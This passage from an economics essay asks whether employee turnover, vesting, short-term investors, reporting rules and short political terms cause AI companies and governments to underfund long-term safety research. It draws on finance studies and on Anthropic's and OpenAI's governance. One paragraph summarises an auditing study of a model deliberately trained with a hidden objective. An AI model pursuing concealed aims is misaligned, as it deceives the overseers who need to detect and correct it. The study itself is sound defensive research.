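Leading researchers have influence over their employers because they are hard to replace and might leave. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reports that researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

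An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. If so, companies may do more safety work when employees can change jobs easily, because employees who disagree with a company can credibly threaten to join a rival. OpenAI, however, attributes its policies mainly to what it sees in its own technology, and Curi points out that executives have also had to respond to safety incidents and a political backlash.

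A threat to resign is strongest when researchers want more safety work but the company needs them for something else. A company that wanted to cut its interpretability programme might not mind if the interpretability team resigned, but it would mind if the people training its next model left in sympathy. Coxon worked on model training, which may be why the resignation mattered even though it didn't involve a safety researcher.

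### Shares that staff keep after leaving

AI companies can also give departing staff a financial reason to care about the future by paying them partly in shares. These shares usually *vest*, meaning that staff earn the right to them gradually by staying. If a company promises a researcher 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years, and the researcher leaves after two, they keep 2,000 and lose the rest. The shares they keep still rise in value if safety work started before they left makes the company more profitable later.

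Vesting therefore encourages people to stay, and vested shares give them a financial stake in the company after they leave. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any shares would have vested, and told Mills that there was no longer anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI. Staff with valuable shares may have less reason to criticise their company in public, especially if they believe criticism will lower the share price.

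According to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026), about 5,300 Anthropic employees held shares worth a combined $232 billion when the company went public in November 2026. That averages about $44 million each, though early employees probably held far more than recent ones.

Even so, one employee's share of the gain from a typical safety project is small. At the offering price of $83, the average holding was about 0.004% of Anthropic's outstanding shares. If funding team A in the interpretability programme raised the company's value by $10 million after costs, the average employee would gain about $400, which is a weak reason to spend three years on a project that might fail. But if a disaster destroyed a tenth of the company's value, the average employee would lose more than $4 million, so staff together have a strong financial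 reason to want someone to prevent it.

Shares also reward anything else that raises profits, such as a popular new product. They give the company no incentive to fund teams B and C, whose work mainly benefits others.

Once staff can sell their shares, their financial stake may end long before safety work pays off. Dina (2026) reports in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that Anthropic staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) describes further releases roughly every two weeks after each earnings report over the following year, until staff and other early holders can sell everything. A three-year interpretability programme that started on the day of the offering would finish about two years after the last restriction ended.

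Selling early does no harm if buyers can see the value of the work and pay for it, as with the insulated flat. But other things move share prices much more than an unfinished research project does. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed the next day at $88.30, a 21% fall with no obvious connection to the quality of its safety research. For an employee who sold that week, the choice of day would have affected the sale price far more than anything the interpretability team had done.

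An AI company could require staff to hold some shares for several years, even after leaving. This would keep some of their money tied to the company's later results, but staff would bear more risk and would probably want higher pay. Competition for researchers also makes such a rule harder to impose. Curi lists favourable vesting schedules among the perks that the most sought-after researchers receive, so a company that insisted on a five-year wait might lose the people it wanted to make more patient.

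In its registration statement, Anthropic said it would issue a special class of stock to employees other than its co-founders. Holders can vote on limited matters but have no right to profits. The special stock therefore gives them no financial reason to vote for a quick rise in the share price, although most of them also own ordinary shares.

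## Investors with short horizons

The turnover argument is weakest for investors, because a shareholder who sells next month can still gain from safety work that pays off in ten years.

Suppose a project costs an AI company $20 million now and will add $78 million to its profits in ten years. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits are worth about $30 million today, so the company becomes $10 million more valuable as soon as it commits to the project. A shareholder who owns 1% and sells next month receives an extra $100,000. The buyer can sell a year later to someone who then has nine years to wait, and later buyers can do the same, so nobody has to hold the shares for the whole ten years.

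An investment that pays off in ten years is worthwhile to a shareholder if the benefit is at least 2.6 times the cost, however quickly shares change hands. A user with a 50% chance of staying each year would need a benefit 2,656 times the cost.

As with the insulation hidden in the walls, this depends on what buyers believe. If they think there is an even chance that the $20 million was wasted, they will pay only $15 million extra for the project, and the seller will lose $5 million. In this example, buyers must be at least two-thirds sure that the money was well spent for the seller to break even.

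Investors are willing to pay for distant profits. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the highest price that day valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. At that rate, buyers were paying about 30 times annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expected far higher profits later.

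Su Han Chan, John Martin and John Kensinger studied 95 announcements of increased research budgets in *Corporate Research and Development Expenditures and Share Value* (1990). On average, share prices rose after the announcements, even when the company's current profits were falling. The gains came from high-technology companies, while prices tended to fall for low-technology ones.

Investors seem to be worse at judging the quality of research. In *Misvaluing Innovation* (2013), Lauren Cohen, Karl Diether and Christopher Malloy compared companies that spent similar amounts on research but differed in how well they had turned past research into sales. Past success predicted future success, yet share prices largely failed to reflect it. An investor who bought the big spenders with good records and bet against those with poor ones would have earned about 11% a year more than the risk justified.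 If investors overlook a public record of past sales, they may well misjudge an interpretability programme that has not yet produced anything.

### Cutting work that investors cannot see

In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), the economist Jeremy Stein showed that managers may cut valuable investments even when investors know exactly what the managers are doing.

Team A of the interpretability programme costs $20 million and brings the company $30 million. Suppose the company will report a profit of $100 million this year if it funds the team and $120 million if it doesn't. Investors see the profit but not whether the company funded the team. When profit is higher than they expected, they can't tell whether the business has improved or the managers have cut something, so they assume that part of the increase will last. An unexpected $20 million of profit therefore raises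 the company's market value by $40 million, made up of the $20 million itself and another $20 million for the extra profits investors now expect in the future.

If investors expect the managers to fund the team, cutting it raises the company's market value by $40 million but lowers its true value by $10 million. Managers who care enough about today's share price will cut the team.

Investors can work this out, so they expect the cut and a profit of $120 million, and they value the company at $10 million less than if it had kept the team. Even so, funding the team would lower the market value by another $40 million, because the company would report a profit of $100 million and investors would take the missing $20 million as a sign of a weakening business. The table gives the market value in each case, in millions of dollars, compared with a company that funds the team and whose investors expect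 it to.

| | Managers fund the team | Managers cut the team |
|---|---|---|
| Investors expect funding | 0 | +40 |
| Investors expect a cut | −50 | −10 |

Whatever investors expect, cutting the team makes the share price $40 million higher than funding it would. The result is the bottom right-hand corner, where investors pay a fair price for a company that is worth less than it could be.

In this example, managers will cut the team if they give the current share price more than 20% of the weight in their decision and long-run value the rest. If investors treated surprise profits as a one-off, the threshold would rise to about 33%. Managers might care about the current price because they plan to sell their own shares, fear a takeover or need to raise money by issuing new shares. They may also be acting for shareholders who are about to sell.

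The problem disappears if investors can see whether the company keeps the team. Cutting it would still add $20 million to this year's profit, but investors would know where the extra profit came from and value the company at $10 million less. Audited disclosures like those Dean and Larsen propose would therefore help even if shareholders kept selling their shares as quickly as they do now.

### Do fast-trading shareholders make a difference?

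Total trading volume is a poor measure of how long most investors keep their shares. If a tenth of a company's shares change hands ten times a year and the rest are never sold, the year's trading volume equals the company's total number of shares, even though the owners of 90% of them sold nothing. Whether short-term investors cause underinvestment depends on which owners the managers are trying to please.

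In *The Influence of Institutional Investors on Myopic R&D Investment Behavior* (1998), Brian Bushee studied American companies facing a fall in profit small enough to reverse by cutting research and development (R&D). Managers were less likely to make such cuts when institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned more of the company. They were more likely to do so when a large share belonged to institutions that traded rapidly and bought stocks that had recently risen. This is some of the most direct evidence for the argument from turnover, but fast traders may also prefer companies whose managers already have short horizons.

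### Meeting the forecast

Analysts forecast the profits of most large listed companies, and managers dislike missing those forecasts. *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2023) reports that almost half of the American executives in one survey would rather turn down a profitable project than miss their target. Terry also examined about 1,500 listed American companies over the period 1990 to 2018. These companies carried out about half of the country's corporate R&D in 2018.

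Many more companies landed just above the forecast than just below it, as one would expect if managers were adjusting their results to reach it. The companies that just met the forecast may have given up some research to do so. Their R&D spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly than that of companies that just missed it, and growth in their new patents over the next four years was 23 points lower. Relabelling research costs as something else could not by itself produce the difference in patents.

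Managers had good reason to worry about missing the forecast. Chief executives and finance chiefs at companies that just met it were paid 3.6% more than those at companies that just missed it, and were 2.8 percentage points less likely to leave within a year. The average chance of leaving was 12.3%. Short-term pressure can therefore cause executive turnover as well as result from it.

Terry warns that these gaps do not measure the effect of meeting a target. Companies with stronger businesses can more easily absorb a last-minute cut, so they may be overrepresented among those that narrowly meet the target.

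Accounting rules help explain why managers cut research first. American companies must subtract R&D from profit immediately but can spread the cost of buildings and equipment over several years. A company that spends $20 million on interpretability researchers reports $20 million less profit this year. If it spends the same amount on computer chips that it expects to use for five years, it reports only about $4 million less. In Terry's data, companies that just met their forecasts and those that just missed them showed no clear difference in spending on buildings and equipment.

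Research on more powerful models also reduces profit immediately, so a company under pressure could cut that instead. It would probably be reluctant to if investors were waiting for its next model. Investors in a young, fast-growing AI company may care more about revenue than profit, so missing a profit forecast may matter less.

### Why owners might want short-term pressure

Terry argues that boards allow this pressure, even if it damages research, because managers would otherwise spend more on research than is good for the owners. A larger research programme brings managers prestige and a bigger organisation to run, and a penalty for missing profit targets discourages them from overspending on it.

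Terry built a model of the economy on this idea and fitted it to the data. In the model, short-term pressure raises the average company's value by about 1%. But it slows economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, because the lost research would have helped other companies and their customers too. The total loss to the public is equivalent to more than 1% of everything people consume.

In Terry's model, then, companies do not underinvest relative to what would maximize their own profit. An owner who intended to keep the shares forever would choose the same kind of pressure as one who planned to sell. Companies still invest less than would be best for society, because they do not receive all the benefits of their research. Whether the model fits an AI safety team depends on whether managers are inclined to overspend on safety. Some founders and researchers may be, since they care about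 safety for its own sake, but society might want more of that spending.

### Listed and private companies

Private companies have fewer shareholders and no daily share price, so they offer another way to test for short-termism. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, compares listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The private companies invested roughly twice as much relative to their size and responded more strongly to new opportunities. The gap was greatest in industries where share prices react most to news about profits, which suggests that pressure from the stock market is a cause.

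However, their data on private companies cover investment in physical assets, not R&D. In *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (2021), Naomi Feldman and colleagues used American corporate tax returns to study both, and found instead that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in R&D. Companies also devoted more of their investment to R&D after listing and less after going private. One likely reason is that companies pay for risky research mainly by selling shares, which is easier on a stock market. Borrowing for research is harder because a bank can seize a factory if the borrower fails to repay, but it can't do much with an unfinished research project.

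Listing on a stock exchange may still change the kind of research a company does. Shai Bernstein, in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), compared companies that listed with others that applied to list but withdrew. Companies often withdraw when the market falls soon after they apply, which has little to do with the quality of their research. The average quality of new patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% at the companies that listed. Skilled inventors left and those who stayed produced less important work, although the companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside.

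These results suggest that the offering could increase Anthropic's research budget while making it harder to keep the people who do the most original work. None of the three studies covered safety research, and few of the companies in them were nearly as large as Anthropic.

### Research that takes too long to prove itself

Medical research is a closer match for work with a ten-year payoff. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams examined cancer trials registered since 1973. To show that a cancer drug saves lives, researchers usually have to wait until enough patients in the comparison group have died. That happens quickly for advanced cancers and slowly for early ones, so the survival rate predicts trial length well.

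Cancers that patients survive for longer had fewer trials. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of patients alive after five years was associated with about 9% fewer trials, and very few trials tested ways to prevent cancer. The shortfall was larger among privately funded trials than publicly funded ones.

Patents may explain some of what looks like short-termism here. A patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually apply for one before trials begin. If the trials take three years, the company has up to 17 years to sell the drug without competition. If they take 15 years, it has only five, unless it gets an extension. Even an owner who never intended to sell the company would prefer the shorter trials. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the gap comes from impatient investors and how much from patent law.

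Blood cancers were an exception, as longer survival was not associated with less research. Doctors can often tell from blood and bone marrow tests whether a treatment is working, and regulators accept these results as evidence long before survival data are available.

An early test of whether safety research works could help AI companies much as early measures of a drug's effect help drug companies, though AI companies depend less on patents. Researchers could, for example, plant a fault in a model and see whether others can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed. An AI company could publish such results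 every year, giving investors some evidence of progress well before a method had prevented any real harm. But planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so success in these tests may not carry over, just as a drug that improves a blood test does not always lengthen lives.

### Executives who are about to sell

Executives' own shares can shorten their horizons. Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen studied this in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017), using the dates when chief executives' shares vested and could be sold. Boards had usually set those dates several years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect the company's opportunities when the shares vested.

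Investment grew more slowly in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares were due to vest. In a 2013 draft of the paper, R&D growth was lower for chief executives at the 75th percentile of vesting shares than for those at the 25th, by 0.11% of the company's assets, or 37% of the average growth rate. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic profit guidance in quarters when more shares were due to vest.

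A longer vesting period might therefore help, and Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal found some evidence that it does. In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (2017), they compared companies where shareholders narrowly approved proposals to link executive pay to long-term results with companies where such proposals narrowly failed. Approval led to higher company value and more innovation. Operating profits fell slightly at first and then rose. The votes for these proposals also suggest that shareholders don't only want quick profits.

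At an AI company, the date when leaders can sell their shares matters more than when most employees can, because a chief executive can cancel an entire programme. An engineer who plans to sell can at most choose a different project.

### How often companies report

Stein's problem arises whenever a company publishes its profits, so one proposed remedy is to publish them less often. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, introduced quarterly reports in 1970. In September 2025, President Trump called for companies to report every six months instead, partly so that managers could focus on running their businesses. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, welcomed the idea and said the agency would propose a change.

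The evidence from earlier changes in reporting frequency is mixed. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam, 2018) examines American companies between 1950 and 1970, when many moved from annual to half-yearly or quarterly reports. Companies that began reporting more often cut investment considerably compared with similar companies that did not, and their sales later grew more slowly.

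Britain required companies to publish quarterly updates from 2007 and dropped the rule in 2014. Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal found in *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017) that neither change had a clear effect on investment. Fewer than 10% of companies had stopped issuing the updates by the end of 2015. The British updates could be mostly text rather than full accounts, which may be why they put less pressure on managers than American quarterly reports did.

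Less frequent reports would also leave investors with less information. If an AI company cut its safety research in January, shareholders might not learn of the saving until the summer. Managers would have fewer occasions to improve their figures, but more to gain each time because each report would matter more. For hidden work such as interpretability, the content of the reports is likely to matter more than their number.

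### Is the damage large?

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, argues that people greatly exaggerate the harm done by impatient shareholders. In Project Syndicate's *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?*, he points out that many studies have found no short-termism at listed companies, and that the studies that do find it usually report small effects. In one survey, 78% of executives said they would sacrifice some of the company's value to keep profits steady, but only 2% would make a large sacrifice.

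Economy-wide trends don't fit the theory well either. American companies have reduced their investment in factories and machines, but so have companies in countries where stock markets matter less. American corporate R&D has grown faster than the economy. Roe accepts that R&D might have grown even faster with different stock-market rules, but says nobody has shown this.

Terry's results are less of a contradiction than they seem. A loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year is small enough to go unnoticed among everything else that affects an economy, and Terry estimates it with a model, not by observing a country without short-term pressure. R&D totals are also a poor guide to safety work, because a company could double its research budget and still cut a safety programme whose results investors can't see.

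Roe also objects that protecting executives from shareholders gives more power to the executives, who may be no better at looking after the public. Studies disagree about whether such protection helps innovation. Julian Atanassov found in *Do Hostile Takeovers Stifle Innovation?* (2013) that American companies produced fewer and less important patents after their states passed laws making takeovers harder. Thomas Chemmanur and Xuan Tian, in *Do Antitakeover Provisions Spur Corporate Innovation?* (2018), compared companies where shareholder votes on takeover protections were close, and found that protection increased innovation.

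### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has gone unusually far in protecting its leaders from shareholders. The public can buy only its ordinary Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on general matters however many other shares exist, so the founders can outvote all other shareholders on these matters if they agree with one another. If most of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

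However, *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, rather than the founders, elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested, so a fall in the share price should not cost them money. Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters.

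Share classes with unequal votes have become common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. This suggests that investors can do well without much say. It doesn't show that founder control improves performance, since founders with the most promising companies are best placed to insist on it.

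These arrangements protect against a new group of shareholders replacing the board and cancelling long-payoff safety work, but the share price still matters. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. It kept about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale, so it is unlikely to need more money immediately. To raise $20 billion later, it would have to issue 241 million shares at $83 each, or 268 million if the price had fallen by 10%. The founders' votes would be unaffected, but they would own a smaller part of the company.

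This is one of the conditions under which the managers Stein describes cut hidden work. Anthropic's suppliers also have some influence that doesn't depend on votes. Their contracts set conditions for when Anthropic can draw on the financing they offer and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner notes, however, that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

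The people who hold control can also leave. The founders lose their share of control if fewer than three of the seven remain at Anthropic for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that, but considers the trust better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and the existing trustees choose new ones. Two of the four trustees in October 2026, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, had joined since June. A body meant to represent the long term can therefore have high turnover itself. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The agreement governing the trust may include more detail about this,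 but it is not public, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

Founders can also keep control of a company after giving away most of their financial stake in it. Each founder had about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% and keep their say over the controlling vote. A founder who did so would gain little from a quick rise in the share price, but would also lose little money if the company neglected its future.

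### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly. The company filed confidentially for a US listing on 8 June 2026, according to *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (CNA, 2026). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman, the chief executive, ruled out listing that year. He said that with so much happening in AI safety, it would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public, and that OpenAI sometimes has to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

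The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, controls OpenAI's business, which is a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints all of the business's directors and can replace them at any time. When the company adopted this structure in October 2025, the foundation owned 26% of the business, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

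Shareholders have one way to push back, which is to remove directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the company's original plan, says that this takes a two-thirds vote of shareholders, and that shareholders other than the foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share had one vote and the foundation voted its 26% against removal, the others would need about 90% of the remaining votes. They would then have to wait a year to remove a majority, and the foundation would appoint the replacements.

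The foundation also has a safety committee that can stop the company from releasing a model. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, must balance the two. But nearly all the same people sit on both of OpenAI's boards, and Not For Private Gain doubts that they can always keep their two roles separate.

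OpenAI has also given its foundation a financial reason to think far ahead. The foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would take growth of about 17% a year. A quick rise followed by a collapse would earn it nothing extra. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this reward could make the foundation favour speed when the public would benefit from caution. The reward encourages the foundation to protect the company's future value, but it is no larger if the company also avoids harming other people.

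### An owner who never sells

Roe separates the question of *when* a company pays for its actions from the question of *who* pays. If a company skips repairs today and faces a larger bill in ten years, the problem is timing, and more patient owners would fix it. Patience would not help if a company pollutes a river and never pays for the damage, because its owners would make the same choice even if they planned to keep their shares for a century.

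Suppose someone owns all of an AI company worth $1 trillion and will never sell it. In five years, one of its models might cause a disaster that would destroy the company and do $4 trillion of damage to everyone else. A safety programme would reduce the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points. Ignoring discounting, the programme is worth $1 billion to the owner and $5 billion to society as a whole.

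If the programme costs $500 million, the permanent owner will pay for it, but an owner who plans to sell next year to buyers who can't see the programme will not. In this case, turnover prevents the investment. If the programme costs $2 billion, neither owner will pay, although society would gain $3 billion.

Making the company liable for the damage would not change the permanent owner's mind, because the disaster would already have cost the owner everything the company was worth. Insurance could help if the insurer charged less for a safer company, but the insurer would have to be able to cover the loss. Anthropic warns in its filing that the entire insurance industry might not have enough capacity for a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

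The answer changes if the owners have other investments. Suppose $2 trillion of the outside damage would fall on other listed companies, and the AI company belongs to investment funds that own the same proportion of every company on the market. Together these funds would lose $3 trillion in the disaster, so the programme is worth $3 billion to them and they would want the company to spend the $2 billion. They would want this even if they planned to sell next year, provided that buyers could see the programme and valued the protection it gave to all their shares. At Anthropic, though, such funds could not insist on it, because the founders would outvote them, just as they would outvote investors who wanted a quick profit.

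## Politicians and officials with short terms

The argument from turnover fits politicians better than investors, because politicians cannot sell their offices when they leave. A minister might neglect a ten-year safety programme because the minister's term may end before the benefit arrives, because voters may not reward prevention even when they can see it in time, or because a successor may cancel the programme. Longer terms would help with the first problem but would not make voters reward prevention. Cancellation destroys the benefit for everyone, so even a minister who cared only about the year 2040 might refuse to fund a programme that the next government was likely to scrap.

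Suppose a new testing agency costs $50 million to set up and prevents $10 million of harm in each of the next ten years. Elections take place after four and eight years, and each has a 40% chance of bringing in a government that abolishes the agency. Without discounting, the risk of abolition reduces the expected benefit from $100 million to about $71 million, so the agency is still worth its cost. Now suppose the $50 million paid for research that produced its whole $100 million benefit in year ten. The research would have only a 36% chance of surviving both elections, so its expected benefit would be $36 million, too little to justify the spending.

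### Voters and disaster preparedness

The best evidence on whether voters reward prevention comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined county results from the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of federal disaster spending. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They then compared changes in each county's vote with changes in federal spending there, after allowing for national swings.

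Spending on disaster preparedness saved far more than it cost. The government spent about $670 million on preparedness over two election cycles, so 1% more would have cost $6.7 million. Healy and Malhotra estimate that this would have reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%, or $49 million, which is more than $7 for every dollar spent. Over the whole life of the projects, the saving was about $15 per dollar. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

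When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the vote share of the president's party there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes.

Short terms don't seem to be the main reason. About 45% of preparedness spending went to projects that started and finished within one presidential term, and voters ignored those too. The test is imperfect because a flood wall finished in a president's third year may not hold back a flood until long after the president has left. But it shows that finishing a project before the election isn't enough to win voters' support.

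Delay can't be the whole explanation, since voters also ignored some kinds of relief. They rewarded payments to individuals but not, for example, grants to towns for clearing debris. They may be responding to money they receive themselves. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so nobody can tell from these data whether voters would reward a grant to raise their own house above flood level.

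Sean Gailmard and John Patty argue in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that voters may also have sensible reasons to be wary of prevention. Before a flood, it is hard to tell a useful levee from a favour to a construction company, but afterwards anyone can see who needs help. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, Scott Ashworth and colleagues show that disasters can change how rational people vote by revealing how well a government copes.

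Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending an extra $1 per person on preparedness, or $291 million in total, would have left the public about $4 billion better off. Politicians might have spent that much if voters had rewarded preparedness only about an eighth as strongly as they rewarded relief. The calculation assumes that additional projects would work as well as earlier ones, which is optimistic if the government did the most urgent ones first.

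A disaster can make prevention popular for a short time. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

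Publicity might help preparedness programmes win votes. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare for disasters with local businesses. The Democrats' vote in 2000 held up 1.9% better in those communities than elsewhere, although other differences between the places could be responsible. Even if voters appreciated the programme, the new Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area, where people credited it with limiting the damage.

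Voters probably find it harder to reward politicians for AI safety than for flood defence. In 95% of the cases Healy and Malhotra examined, the county had suffered at least one disaster costing $50,000 or more in the three years before the election, so voters knew what they were preparing for. Nobody has yet experienced the kind of AI disaster that the interpretability programme is meant to prevent.

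### Governors who cannot run again

Term limits let researchers study how politicians act when they cannot seek re-election. Besley and Case, in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), examined American governors from 1950 to 1986. They reasoned that a governor in a final term should care less about the future than one who hopes for another term. When Democratic governors could not run again, they taxed and spent more, and incomes in their states fell. Term limits also affected minimum wages and compensation for injured workers.

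However, governors in their final term have usually been in office longer than others, and voters have already chosen them twice. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, separated the effects of these differences from the effect of hoping for re-election by comparing states that allowed only one term with states that allowed two or more. First-term governors have similar experience, but only some can run again, so comparing them shows the effect of hoping for re-election. Governors in their only permitted term and governors in their second and final term are both barred from running again, so comparing them shows the effect of experience and of having won twice.

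Incentives and experience both mattered. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again and under those who had already won re-election. The two effects were about the same size, which helps explain why the pattern Besley and Case found later faded. As states replaced one-term limits with two-term limits, final-term governors became more experienced, which made up for their weaker incentives.

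Of these results, borrowing costs are the most relevant to long-payoff work, because lenders care whether a state can repay them many years later. None of the others measures prevention. If voters ignore prevention, the hope of re-election may even lead governors to do less of it and more of what voters notice.

In Smart and Sturm's model in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability*, term limits make office less valuable, so politicians act more on their own views. A politician who no longer needs votes may therefore do more for the future, if the politician personally cares about it. In the model, term limits also help voters see what politicians really want and remove those they disagree with, so a two-term limit can be better for voters than no limit.

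Voters who care strongly about one issue can also influence politicians on matters that most people ignore. List and Sturm (2006) found that governors who could run again adjusted state environmental spending to attract such voters more than governors in their final term did. Similarly, a few hundred thousand people who would change their vote over AI safety might matter more to a senator than millions who tell a pollster they are worried about it.

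The most direct evidence on term length comes from Argentina, where legislators were assigned terms by lot. Members of the lower house received two or four years in 1983, and senators received two, four or six years in 2001. In *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi found that legislators with longer terms worked harder, as measured by attendance, bills introduced and similar indicators. They concluded that these legislators made more effort because they had longer to benefit from it. Since the terms were assigned by lot, the difference is unlikely to reflect the kind of person who got a longer one. However, greater effort on these measures doesn't show that longer terms would lead politicians to fund ten-year research.

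### Leaving less for a rival

A government that expects to lose office also has reason to spend money now so that its opponents can't spend it later. *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1990) models two parties that want to spend public money on different things. The party in power can borrow, which leaves less for whoever governs next.

Suppose the government collects $100 million this term and $100 million next term, and one party wants to spend it all on defence while the other wants to spend it all on parks. Suppose also that the value of spending is the square root of the amount, so each additional dollar does less good than the one before. If the defence party were certain to stay in power, it would spend $100 million in each term. With an 80% chance of staying, it would borrow about $22 million. With a 50% chance, it would borrow $60 million,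 spending $160 million now and leaving $40 million for the next government.

The defence party in this example borrows because it thinks its opponents will waste the money, not because it is impatient. If both parties wanted the same thing, it would borrow nothing even if it were certain to lose. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, too, debt grows as the parties disagree more and as the government becomes more likely to lose office.

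Long-payoff safety work is like saving because it leaves something useful to the next government. An outgoing government should be willing to pay for a testing agency if it expects its successor to use the agency in much the same way. It may be reluctant if it expects the successor to close the agency or use it to put pressure on companies that support the opposition. Agreement between parties could therefore encourage such work more than longer terms would.

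Expecting to lose can also encourage politicians to make their policies harder to reverse. A government with two years left might write its testing rules into law so that its successor would need a vote in Congress to remove them.

### When governments pay early

Governments do sometimes impose costs now for benefits that arrive decades later. *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), by the political scientist Alan Jacobs, studies how Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States designed and reformed their public pensions. Some governments raised contributions many years before they needed the money. Jacobs argues that this happens when politicians feel secure about the next election, believe the investment will bring large benefits to society, and work within institutions that let them overcome opposition from the groups that would pay.

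In 1997, for example, Canada's federal government and most of the provinces agreed to raise pension contributions from under 6% of earnings to 9.9% by 2003, and to invest the surplus. The governing Liberals faced a divided opposition, so they could risk annoying some voters. The reform was also hard to undo, because major changes to the pension plan need the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, containing two-thirds of the population.

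Where later politicians can more easily undo a plan to save, people may refuse to save at all. The American Social Security Act of 1935 would have built up a large reserve, but in 1939 Congress scaled the plan back, partly because critics expected politicians to spend the money on other things.

These cases show that short terms don't make long-term investment impossible. However, pensions are easier to plan than AI safety. An actuary can estimate fairly well how many people will be 65 in 2050, but there is no comparable estimate of how much harm the interpretability programme would prevent. Pensioners also vote and know they will receive the benefit.

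### American AI policy since 2023

The table applies these ideas to recent American policies.

| Policy | Who bears the cost now | When the benefit comes | How a successor could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of October 2023 | Federal agencies and AI developers | Some within months, more as agencies gain experience | By signing another order |
| Federal AI testing centre | Taxpayers | Gradually, as staff and methods improve | By cutting its budget, staff or independence |
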